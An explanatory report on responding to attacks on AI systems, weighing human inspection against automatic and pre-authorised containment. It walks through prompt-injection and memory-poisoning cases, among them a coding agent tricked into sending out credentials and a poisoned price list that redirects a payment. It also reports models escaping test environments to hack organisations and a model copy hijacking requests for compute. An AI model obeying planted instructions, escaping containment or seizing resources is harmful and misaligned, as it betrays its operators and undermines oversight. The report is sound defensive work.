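# Responding to attacks on AI systems: human inspection, automatic countermeasures and the time each takes

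## Attacks on AI systems and how the response is timed

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to steal from it, corrupt it or turn it against the people who run or use it. Incident response means noticing such an attack, stopping it and repairing the damage. Security teams did this for ordinary computer networks long before language models existed, and much of their practice carries over. People still disagree about how much of the response should run automatically and how much should wait until a person has looked at the evidence, since harm keeps growing during the wait.

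*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), workshop slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides AI incidents into those in which someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and those in which the system causes harm because people misuse it or it malfunctions. Attacks used to be a small part of the total. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, cites as background a count of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. That count ends before language models came into wide use and before they could send email or run code.

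### The attacks

Some attacks begin before a model is in service. In data poisoning, an attacker slips examples into a model's training data, which can change its behaviour, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden response that only a certain input triggers. Attackers also tamper with third-party components used to build AI systems, such as downloaded models, plug-ins and software packages. On 31 March 2026, two newly published update packages for Axios, a popular code library for web requests, began downloading from a server controlled by an attacker, Microsoft reported on its security blog. Axios is not AI software, but an AI service that depends on it is exposed in the same way as any other program that does.

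Prompt injection works on a model already in use. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and does not reliably distinguish between them. An attacker can type instructions in directly or hide them in a web page, email or file that the model will process later. The danger is greatest with agents, which are models that plan steps and carry them out through software tools. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks a coding agent to summarise recent issues on a software project. One issue contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the project's history, but the logs show only steps that look legitimate.

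Attackers often want credentials, such as passwords, keys and access tokens. Agents hold these for mail, payments and cloud services. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) points out that a token with broader rights than the agent needs lets an intruder move from one service to the next.

Mass misuse requires no break-in, because the attacker signs up like any customer, often many times. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include a state that uses multiple accounts with an AI provider to run hacking operations, and an outsider who trains an uncensored copy of a model on the original's answers. The provider faces much the same timing problem as in a break-in, since the accounts keep working until a person or an automatic system closes them.

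The intruder may also be an AI agent. In its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reports numerous intrusions at American public bodies and infrastructure operators in which language-model agents automated stages of the work. CISA says the techniques and weaknesses are not new, but the attacks are faster and larger in scale. Lorica's *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (2026) describes the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where investigators reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days.

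### How an attack cascades

In a cascading attack, the attacker uses each compromised part (data, model, credential or agent) to compromise the next.

A wholesaler runs three agents over a shared store of documents. One answers staff questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches an index of company documents and adds the closest matches to the model's input. On Monday, a supplier's price list enters the index with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank details with a new account number. The instruction has no effect until Wednesday, when an employee asks about that supplier's terms. The agent retrieves the price list, follows the instruction, changes the supplier's record and stores a note of the change in a memory that all three agents share. On Thursday, the agent that prepares invoices reads the note and treats it as fact. The agent that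 makes payments then pays the invoice to the new account.

By Thursday, deleting the price list achieves very little, because the false account number is also in the supplier's record, the shared memory and an invoice, where it looks like the company's own data. Dehghantanha compares a poisoned index to a latent bug that only certain searches trigger, and notes that hidden instructions may not take effect for hours or days.

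*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning through agents' memory, gives the persistence a simple form. Let Mₜ be the contents of memory after session t, and τₜ the record of everything that happened in that session, including each document the agent read. Then

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where U stands for whatever the memory system does when it writes: extracting facts, merging entries and so on. The next session starts from a user's request xₜ₊₁ and draws its context from the same memory:

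cₜ₊₁ = ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁)

where ρ is the search. A poisoned document forms part of τ, so it can pass into M, and from M into the context of any later session. The attacker in this model never touches the system prompt, the users' requests or the memory software. One document is enough, and its effects can accumulate.

Agents that share memory can pass the problem to one another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that store records of which tools solved earlier tasks. If one agent is compromised, the others can learn its bad behavior as policy. Compromising one agent can also give an attacker the use of another's rights. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance* is a law firm's summary of advice released in May by CISA (2026) and five partner agencies in the US and allied countries. It warns that a compromised agent with few permissions can affect a more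 privileged one that takes its output as input. In the wholesaler's case, the question-answering agent had no power to pay anyone, but the attack did not require it to have that power.

Dehghantanha graded the literature and found that the evidence for attacks through tools and retrieval comes mostly from peer-reviewed work. Malicious messages have also passed between agents in early test environments, but research on stopping this spread is largely in preprints.

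### The intervals of a response

The time between the start of a compromise and the return of normal service can be divided into five intervals. The first ends when monitoring flags something as unusual. The second ends when a person or a rule rates the flag serious enough to call a responder or trigger an automatic measure, which makes it an alarm. The third ends with a decision. The fourth ends with containment, meaning that the attack can no longer spread or do further harm, even though its cause is still there. The fifth ends with recovery.

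A flag does not always warrant an alarm. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* gives two examples from Microsoft's instructions for investigating its own AI products. The instructions treat a marker that software has detected a jailbreak (an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety rules) as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. More than 50 uses of the Copilot assistant by one person in an hour is an outlier worth checking, but an enthusiastic employee or an automated workflow can produce the same pattern. Calling out a responder for the enthusiastic employee would be a false alarm, because there is no attack.

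Two standard measures run across these intervals. Dwell time is the time from the start of a compromise to its discovery. It covers the wait for a flag and usually the wait for an alarm as well, since a flag may sit in a log that nobody reads. Time to contain runs from the start of the compromise to its containment, and Dehghantanha defines it as one timestamp minus another:

time to contain = t(contain) − t(start)

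Time to contain may end with action by an automatic kill-switch or a human operator. It is the sum of every interval except recovery. Cutting one interval by a fraction f therefore cuts the total by a fraction equal to f times that interval's share of the total. The invented figures below show how much that share matters.

| Interval | What ends it | Slow detection | Fast detection |
|---|---|---|---|
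| Compromise to flag | Monitoring marks something unusual | 20 hours | 3 minutes |
| Flag to alarm | A person or rule rates the flag serious | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| Alarm to decision | A person or rule chooses a measure | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Decision to containment | The measure takes hold | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| **Time to contain** | | **24 hours** | **65 minutes** |
| Containment to recovery | Normal service resumes | 3 days | 3 days |

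If the organisation replaces its 40-minute human decision with a rule that acts instantly, it gives up human judgement for faster containment. With slow detection, time to contain falls from 24 hours to 23 hours and 20 minutes, a cut of under 3%, while with fast detection it falls from 65 minutes to 25, a cut of more than 60%. Whether automating the decision is worth the risk therefore depends partly on how quickly the existing monitoring detects attacks.

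Real values are hard to obtain because the moment of compromise is often discovered only afterwards, if at all. It can also be ambiguous. The attack on the wholesaler could be dated from Monday, when the price list entered the index, or from Wednesday, when an agent acted on it. Dehghantanha recommends drills in which a team sets off harmless incidents at known times, times each shutdown, and reports the median and the slowest cases. Because these incidents are easy to detect, the drills measure the later intervals better than they measure the wait for a flag.

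### Three countermeasures

Rollback returns a model and the parts it depends on to an earlier saved state, such as a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Data validation checks data before a model trains on it, retrieves it or acts on it. Suspect data is quarantined, so nothing uses it until someone has checked it. Service restriction limits who can use an AI system, how fast they can use it or what they can use it for, or stops the service entirely.

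Which response helps depends on what the attacker reached. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has separate playbooks for detecting poisoned training data and prompt injection. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems*, which introduces the framework, asks whether responders should restore an earlier version of the model, purge poisoned memory or rebuild the database behind a retrieval index. Restoring an earlier version would not help the wholesaler, because the attacker never altered the weights. Suspending the payments agent would stop the loss within minutes, and validation at the index on Monday might have prevented it.

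### Why AI incidents differ from software faults

When an ordinary program fails, a responder can replay the input, reproduce the fault, trace it to a piece of code and prove that the repair works. *Incident response for AI* (Microsoft, 2026) explains why this routine does not work for a language model. The same prompt may give a harmful answer one day and a harmless one the next. The cause may lie in training data, retrieved documents, the user's input or some combination, and an investigation may narrow these down without isolating a single defect. Brennen estimates that understanding a failure can take up to weeks. Many AI systems also keep few records in order to protect users' privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence.

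The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sorts AI systems by whether their operators can observe what is going wrong and whether they can control it. Operators who can control a system but cannot see the cause of a problem tend to switch off too much. An untraceable fault therefore does not by itself justify a fast response, because a fast response to an unknown cause is likely to be broad.

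Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. The company gives this as an illustration and cites no actual case, but a service that answers 1,000 requests a minute produces 10,000 more answers while a reviewer spends ten minutes on one.

Microsoft treats stopping the harm and explaining it as separate tasks. Its responders aim to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs and restricting access, widen those measures over the next 24 hours, and repair the source later. Recovery also takes longer because the system's outputs vary, so one successful test is weak evidence that a repair worked, and the team has to keep monitoring after each one. Much of older practice still applies unchanged, including clear command, early escalation and revoking stolen passwords.

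### Three positions on who acts, and when

One position is that a person should examine the evidence before anyone changes the system, partly because cutting an intruder off ends the chance to watch what the intruder does. Brennen wants every organisation's policy to give guidance on choosing between surveillance and interdiction.

In the opposite position, an alarm immediately triggers automatic containment, and people investigate afterwards. Microsoft's maxim "containment before investigation" is close to this position, although it doesn't specify whether a person or a program does the containing.

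A third position is to act at once, but only through pre-authorised actions, which are containment measures that an organisation has approved and tested before any incident and can use without further approval. In its alert, CISA tells organisations to do something similar by designating people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". A person still triggers the action in CISA's version, but doesn't have to find someone with the authority to approve it. Software can also trigger a pre-authorised action, within limits on, for example, which accounts it may suspend and for how long.

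## The case for inspection by people before anything is changed

People who want a human to inspect an attack before anything is changed accept that this takes time. They argue that a wrong change to a live system can do more harm than the delay, and that someone has to examine the evidence to tell which changes would be wrong.

This view comes from ordinary incident response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST tells responders to check that an incident has really occurred before estimating how severe and urgent it is. For containment, it recommends that staff be able to choose and carry out measures by hand, "instead of or in addition to" automatic ones. It lists automatic containment, such as quarantining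 malware, only as something to consider.

### Harm that depends on context

The same action by an AI system can be an attack or ordinary work, depending on who asked for it and why. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's model Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. They posed as a security firm doing defensive testing, Fortune (2025) reported, and split the work into small tasks that looked innocent one at a time. A real testing firm might send many of the same requests. The difference is whether the target's owner has agreed to the test, and nothing in the conversation can prove that, but a person can telephone the owner and ask.

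Severity depends on context too. Microsoft points out that wrong medical information is more serious than a wrong trivia answer from the same model, and concludes that severity scales can guide judgement but can't replace it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), by Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, reports on a three-day workshop in March 2026 where 30 experts discussed the risks of AI agents. They write that the same capability may be beneficial or harmful depending on the task, the user's intent and the people affected, and that sometimes even the context isn't enough to tell which it is.

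Human reviewers have an advantage only when they have more information than the software. Someone who reads Claude's tasks one at a time, as the attackers intended, has no advantage over a filter. The case for human inspection is strongest for slow misuse by customers who might be legitimate, especially if false alarms are common, because a mistaken ban hurts an innocent person and another hour of checking does little harm. It is very weak when an agent starts sending cloud credentials to an unknown address, because hardly any explanation would justify that and a thief can use the credentials immediately.

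### Someone must answer for the decision

Cutting off an AI service can hurt innocent people, such as the staff and patients of a clinic that loses its booking assistant. A person has to justify the decision to them, because a program can't.

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in hiring and policing. *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can watch for anomalies, override the output and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene".

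The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice many teams point to an organisation chart as evidence of this. It wants to see a named reviewer with the power to decide, a defined trigger for intervening and a route for escalation.

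These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

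Even when they apply, the rules will not require a company to wait for a person before containing an attack. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, for example with a stop button, which is a fast measure. Article 26 requires organisations to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. The nearest thing to compulsory inspection is a rule for remote biometric identification, which bars anyone from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, that rule governs how people use the system's output and does not cover intruders. It also allows exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

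Jenkins and colleagues think a human overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow, not just a formal presence. They also warn that "placing humans out of the resilience loop" to gain efficiency risks producing agents that drift from their original purpose, because an agent that adjusts itself after a failure may create new weaknesses. These are expert opinions from a workshop that took no measurements, and they apply more to the days of recovery than to the first minutes of containment.

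Accountability matters most when a measure affects many people, such as withdrawing a whole service. It is a poor reason to delay pausing one agent's session, which its owner can restart a few minutes later. It also doesn't always require a person to decide at the time, since a manager can answer for a rule they approved last month.

### Evidence that a quick fix destroys

In *Building an AI Incident Response Runbook*, Harkusha (2026) imagines a financial assistant that tells users how to dodge transaction fees. The engineers rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) and delete the logs of the affected sessions to tidy up. When regulators ask what the model told people, the company can't show them, and the deletion looks like deliberate destruction of evidence. Harkusha's rule is to preserve the system's state before rolling anything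 back.

This is harder with AI systems than with ordinary software because much of what shaped an answer exists only briefly. The text in the model's context and the chain of calls to other services disappear unless someone has arranged to record them. Dehghantanha lists what to keep from a compromised agent: tamper-evident logs, the conversation history, snapshots of memory, and the retrieved documents with their versions and sources. If the wholesaler described earlier restored its agents' shared memory to Monday morning's copy, it would remove the false account number but also erase the note that linked the poisoned price list to the payment, unless someone had copied the note first.

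The AI Act also protects evidence. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before investigating a serious incident in any way that alters the system and may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider can still act quickly, as long as it gives this notice first. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

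This argument supports copying records before changing anything, but that doesn't necessarily mean waiting for a person, because software can make the copy. Dehghantanha's own proposal is to revoke a suspect agent's short-lived credentials and restrict its network access while preserving the session for investigators. Human care matters more in slow attacks through memory or training data, where the cause may be weeks old and nobody knows in advance which records will matter. When a thief is using a stolen token, there is little reason to delay revoking it, because doing so destroys almost no evidence.

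### Warning the attacker too early

Suppose an intruder has a stolen password, a poisoned memory entry and a hidden account on a server. A responder finds only the password and cancels it. The intruder then knows that someone is watching, and can use the hidden account to delete traces and set up another way in. If the responder had found all three first, the team could have removed them at the same time.

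In a joint advisory published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), security agencies from five countries similarly advise responders to collect artefacts, logs and data first, and then choose countermeasures that avoid tipping off the adversary. Nelson and colleagues add that a superficial search can lead a team to underestimate an incident, which then continues unnoticed on other machines.

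Some organisations go further and divert the intruder into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch the intruder. Nelson and colleagues advise talking to the legal department first. They also warn that the deliberate delay can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or compromise other systems.

Secrecy is most useful against a patient intruder with several footholds, who would otherwise stay for months. It helps little against a fast attack through a single account, because there is no second foothold to discover and the loss grows with each minute of watching. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, while it was still investigating how far the operation extended. The bans may well have alerted the group, but leaving the accounts open would have let it keep using Claude against its targets.

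### What a competent inspection involves

A manual inspection has five steps, which the wholesaler's case can illustrate. An employee notices on Thursday that a payment has gone to an unfamiliar account.

1. **Preserve the state.** The team copies the document index, the shared memory, the supplier records and the logs of the affected sessions. It also saves the prompts and the model's settings, including temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. A company that hosts its own model saves the weights too.

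2. **Bound the damage.** The team works out which versions of the model, prompts and index were in use, and who used them. The retrieval records show every session in which the price list reached the model, and the change history shows whether other suppliers' details changed. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to look beyond the known targets to other likely ones, so the team also searches the index for similar instructions in other documents.

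3. **Form a hypothesis.** The team suspects that the price list caused the agent to change the account number. There are other possibilities. The supplier may really have changed banks, or someone may have used an employee's stolen password. Each would leave different traces, and a phone call to the supplier can rule out the innocent one.

4. **Test it on a copy.** The team asks Wednesday's question again, once with the price list in the index and once without it. One attempt of each is not enough, because a language model's answers vary. If the model follows the hidden instruction in a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of missing it in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.2, the team needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. At *p* = 0.02, it needs 149.

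5. **Choose a measure.** The team removes the price list and the memory note, corrects the supplier's record and decides whether the payments agent can resume. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long each measure should last, for example an emergency workaround for a few hours, a temporary one for up to two weeks, or a permanent repair.

Few sources say how long these steps take. Harkusha's plan allows an hour for preserving the state, then schedules containment for hours one to four and the assessment of scope for hours four to twelve. These are targets in a template and aren't based on measurements. Under the plan, the team also contains the incident before it has finished diagnosing it, so even this careful approach changes the system before the inspection is over. In the espionage case, Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of the operation. Nelson and colleagues write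 that recovery usually took a day or two when NIST issued its 2012 edition, but now often takes weeks or months.

### The attacker keeps working

The main objection is that the attacker keeps acting while the reviewer reads. The intruder at Hugging Face averaged about 160 actions an hour, so a 40-minute review would have allowed roughly 110 more. Jenkins and colleagues concede that an agent may act faster than a person can review. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, which is hard to reconcile with Harkusha's plan to spend that hour on preservation.

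Supporters of inspection answer that much of the delay comes from poor preparation. Nelson and colleagues note that people can choose containment measures faster when criteria and procedures already exist, and advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. Dehghantanha wants organisations to staff the queues where agents' risky actions await approval, and to show the reviewer the proposed action alongside the documents that prompted it. Microsoft recommends rehearsing unfamiliar scenarios, because settling questions beforehand saves time during an incident.

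Preparation helps, but it is expensive. If 12 alarms arrive each hour and each takes 15 minutes to check, three reviewers will be busy all the time, and a queue will form whenever alarms come in bunches. Covering those three posts day and night takes about 13 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays or sickness.

More reviewers don't guarantee better reviews. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent's confident account of its own actions can encourage automation bias. They also fear that people who must approve too many requests will stop reading them, as most people have with cookie banners. Microsoft says that exhaustion damages judgement in long incidents.

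Rehearsal helps a team find the right person faster and spend less time arguing about what that person may do, but someone still has to read the evidence. The wholesaler had three days between receiving the price list and making the payment, which is plenty of time for a trained team if an alarm reaches it. Once the payments agent had the invoice, the wholesaler may have had only seconds to stop the payment.

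## The case for automatic action, at once or within limits set in advance

When the wholesaler has only seconds to stop a payment, no reviewer can read the evidence in time. Two of the positions described earlier, immediate automatic containment and pre-authorised actions, deal with cases like this. Both can produce the same action equally fast, but they differ over whether software may take a step that nobody approved for that situation.

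### Acting at once

The argument for immediate automatic response is older than AI agents. Vieira, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomic Intrusion Response in Distributed Computing using Big Data*, blame the delay between detecting an intrusion and responding to it mostly on manual work. They cite a 1999 simulation study by Cohen, in which a skilled intruder had an 80% chance of success if defenders took 10 hours to respond, 95% if they took 20, and almost none if they responded immediately. On these figures, most of the benefit of a faster response comes from cutting the last 10 hours. The figures don't show how much of that benefit a company would lose if a person took 40 minutes to decide.

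Vieira and colleagues built a system that compares network traffic with the signatures of known attacks and then picks a response by expected utility. It scores each response against each attack as

U = p / (c + t + 1)

where p is the probability that the response works, c is the cost of carrying it out and t is the time it takes. The system scales cost and time to run from 0 to 1. If it detects two attacks at once, it adds up each response's scores and chooses the highest total. In their worked example, one response scores 0.087 against the first attack and 0.188 against the second, a total of 0.275. It beats a rival that scores 0.118 and 0.133, even though the rival is better against the first attack.

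The formula leaves out the main worry of people who want to inspect first. It has no term for the chance that there is no attack, and c covers the cost of running the response, not the harm to customers who lose their service. The formula also favours drastic measures. Because the denominator can never exceed 3, a response with a 90% chance of working scores 0.3 even at the highest possible cost and delay, which beats a free, instant response with a 29% chance. Automatic responses aren't always instant. When the team tested the system on Amazon's public cloud, the best-scoring response took 950 seconds, or almost 16 minutes.

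O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, apply the argument to AI models already in public use. They warn that without automatic mechanisms, keeping pace with rapid failures "may be extremely difficult". Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. There was no attacker, but as in an attack, losses grew while staff worked out what was happening. The case also counts against automation, because the losses came from software that acted quickly and wrongly, and an automatic response can do the same.

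Some harm also cannot be undone. If a model explains how to design a new pathogen, the user has the text as soon as it appears, and a later review cannot take it back. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want a safety filter to be able to block such an answer without asking anyone. The same argument applies to the theft of a model's weights, even if the thief is slow, because the weights need to be copied only once and any review that starts afterwards is too late.

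An automatic trigger can also help when a company is reluctant to act. Withdrawing a model breaks customers' products, costs revenue and may send users to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues list these as reasons why developers might fail to act, and suggest automatic triggers as one way to make sure a company keeps to its committed thresholds. A manager who would hesitate to switch off a profitable service may find it easier to approve the threshold months earlier.

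Nuclear power stations shut reactors down automatically when sensors report abnormal readings, and stock exchanges halt trading after sharp falls. O'Brien and colleagues offer both as models. In both cases, though, engineers or regulators know which measurements matter and how to stop safely. It is harder to say which measurement would show that someone has poisoned an agent's memory. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automation mainly where developers have clearly defined both the threat and the threshold.

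Calls for automatic action became more insistent in 2026. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, says it is time to take AI "off the leash", because autonomous AI lets defenders find and repair threats at machine speed. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, collected reactions from the security industry to CISA's November alert on intrusions by AI agents. Roy Katmor, head of Orchid Security, said that companies can't counter autonomous attacks "by simply hiring more people", and asked the government to fund defensive automation and set standards for automated containment. Katmor has a commercial interest in the matter, because Orchid sells software for managing digital identities.

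Not every vendor agreed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told organisations to hire more staff now. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security criticised the industry for "pitching AI tools as the sole antidote to AI-driven attacks" and recommended tighter limits on access. Keeper sells access controls, so Guccione has a commercial interest too.

Practitioners seem to be moving towards automation. Cybersecurity Dive's sponsored article *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026) reports that 91% of security practitioners in a survey planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. That is weak evidence for immediate containment, because "more autonomy" could mean only letting AI sort alarms.

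The best argument for acting at once may be that some organisations have nobody on duty. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security vendor, told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have a handful of IT staff and no one watching alerts overnight. If an alarm goes off there at 2 a.m., nothing will be done until morning unless the system acts automatically, because the organisation can't afford to have someone assess alerts carefully at that hour.

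Yet the same utility shows why speed isn't enough. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos said that whoever gets the alert at 2 a.m. may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Software that cuts off a suspect machine will get this wrong unless someone who understands the plant has decided beforehand what can be safely disconnected.

### Choosing the measures beforehand

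Pre-authorisation allows the slow part of the decision to be done before an attack, without time pressure. The people who understand the plant can list which machines are safe to disconnect, test the list and approve it. During an attack, software or a duty officer only has to apply the list.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend requiring stronger evidence for more severe measures. A company should need little evidence to filter a model's outputs, because a mistake does little harm, and much stronger evidence to shut the model down. If the threshold for a severe measure is too low, the company will keep withdrawing its service needlessly. They add that a company whose threshold is too high could fail to prevent a catastrophe.

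An invented case illustrates the approach. Between 1 and 2 a.m., a language model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. To gain computing power, one copy of the model has been hijacking requests meant for other copies. The company has a rule that if users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, software temporarily closes the service to everyone except a small group of essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has examined the answers and concluded that there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the team's playbook allows its leader to order an emergency shutdown without further approval.

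Automatic triggers that rely on complaints can act late. In this story, only about a tenth of the irrelevant answers reach a person who can mark them. If the 3% limit applies to all requests and every one of those people complains, complaints reach only 1.5% when 15% of answers are bad. They reach 3% when 30% are bad, at about 3 a.m., and the rule then acts immediately, roughly two hours after the trouble began. The essential customers, whom the rule exempts, keep receiving bad answers until the team orders the full shutdown.

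Automatic action also allows a sensible division of work, in which software applies a temporary measure on weak evidence and a person orders a severe one after reading what the model wrote. O'Brien and colleagues want people to be able to act below the threshold too, since no list of triggers will cover every failure. As an example of how to share that authority, they cite the Andon cord, which Toyota introduced so that any production-line worker could stop the line.

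### What governments and Microsoft recommended in 2026

American agencies issued three relevant documents in 2026. All of them favour preparation, but they differ in how much they leave to software.

In guidance on AI agents published in May, CISA and its partners tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by the AI company TinyFish. An organisation following this advice will prefer measures it can undo, such as a temporary hold, to measures it can't, such as deleting an account. In its announcement, CISA also recommends against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. That advice applies equally to an AI agent that defends the network, because an agent with the power to suspend any account would be a serious danger if an attacker took control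 of it.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, comes closest to endorsing automatic containment. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI.) Under the first practice, a company writes a policy that matches responses to defined scenarios. It also builds "infrastructure for automated enforcement" and ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and tests its controls before using them. The second practice adds severity scores and drills.

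According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, these practices followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The practices therefore deal with agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. A footnote excludes behaviour caused mainly by prompt injection or a planted backdoor, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions, so the wholesaler's agents would fall outside the definition. The same stop mechanism would work on a hijacked agent, but a company would need different triggers, since a hijacked agent may be doing the kind of task its owner gave it, such as paying an invoice.

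Even here, people still make the larger decisions. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives, once they know the risks, to be more personally involved in pausing or restarting a project. Automated enforcement is compatible with this if software stops a single agent and executives decide what happens to the project. The agencies also tell companies to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.

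In its alert of 30 November, CISA leaves less to software. It recommends pre-approved measures for designated people to carry out, which Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, accurately describes as "advance authorization". The alert does not call for machines to contain an attack on their own, although CISA does tell organisations to improve their detection of automated intrusions, for example by watching for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools. It also asks teams to practise collecting evidence quickly, which partly addresses the worry that fast responses could destroy evidence.

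The FBI followed on 1 December with Countershift, a six-step plan for keeping essential services running. Eichenbaum summarised its advice on speed as deciding in advance who has authority to act, then giving them the means.

Authorising a person in advance saves much of the time that full automation would save, if that person answers the phone. In the earlier fast-detection example, automating the decision cut the time to contain the attack from 65 minutes to 25. A designated employee who needs 10 minutes to answer, read the alarm and apply the approved measure would cut it to 35. The gap between automated and human response is much wider at an organisation where nobody is on call.

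Microsoft, which sells security products, assigns different work to each stage of the response outlined earlier.

| Stage | Time | What responders do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the bleed | First hour | Block known bad inputs, apply filters and restrict access |
| Fan out and strengthen | Next 24 hours | Look for broader patterns and extend the measures to thousands of related items |
| Fix at the source | As long as it takes | Update classifiers, adjust the model and change the wider system |

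Microsoft calls automation essential in the second stage, where "manual review cannot keep pace". This argument is partly about volume, which is a separate problem from speed. A person may be quick enough to block one bad input but can't check thousands of similar ones in a day.

Investigation starts alongside containment, and the first two stages allow time for a proper repair, so early measures can be crude. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs a necessary stopgap but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt. Someone has to remove or replace the early measures later, which is easy to forget once the emergency is over. Giving them an expiry date is one way to make sure it happens.

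### A pre-authorised rule in full

The wholesaler could write the following rule for its payments agent. All the details are invented.

| Part | The wholesaler's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent prepares a payment to a bank account that is new or has changed in the past 30 days, and no employee has logged a phone call in which the supplier confirmed the change |
| Measure | Software copies the supplier's record, its change history and the agents' shared memory, then holds the payment |
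| Scope | All unsent payments to that supplier. The rule may not suspend the agent or hold payments to anyone else |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. on the next working day. If nobody has decided by then, software cancels the held payments and an employee must issue them again |
| Who is told | The finance manager on duty and the head of security, by phone and immediately |
| Who can reverse it | The finance manager or a named deputy, after phoning the supplier on the number in the signed contract. No agent can release a hold |

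On Thursday, the payments agent prepares to pay the invoice to the account that the attacker supplied. The account number changed on Wednesday and nobody has phoned the supplier to confirm it, so the software copies the records and holds the payment. The manager calls the supplier and learns that it hasn't changed banks. The money is safe, and the investigation starts with the evidence intact. The poisoned price list is still in the index and could mislead an agent again, but the software would also hold any payment to another unconfirmed account.

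Several details are needed because the attacker may control an agent. The log of phone calls must be kept where no agent can write to it, or a hijacked agent could record a call that never took place. The manager uses the phone number in the contract because the attacker may also have changed the one in the supplier's record.

The hold needs a default outcome as well as an expiry time. If the hold lapsed and the payment went through, the attacker would only have to wait until Friday evening. Cancelling is a safe default for a payment, because the money stays where it is and the worst result is an annoyed supplier. But if nobody reviews the suspension of a clinic's booking assistant, restoring a limited service may be safer than leaving patients unable to make appointments.

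The rule's scope limits the damage from false alarms. Suppose a merger between two banks gives 60 genuine suppliers new account numbers in one week. The rule could hold payments to all of them, and at ten minutes a call the finance team would spend ten hours on the phone, but the wholesaler could still pay everyone else. If many payments are held at once, the manager may suspect a wider attack and suspend the agent altogether. The rule is designed to leave that decision to a person.

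Before switching the rule on, the wholesaler should run it for a month in a mode that only records what it would have held. It can then send a fake invoice to check that the hold works and that the manager's phone rings. Afterwards, someone should review every hold, count the false alarms and adjust the trigger, because the assumptions behind the rule would otherwise go unchecked after its approval.

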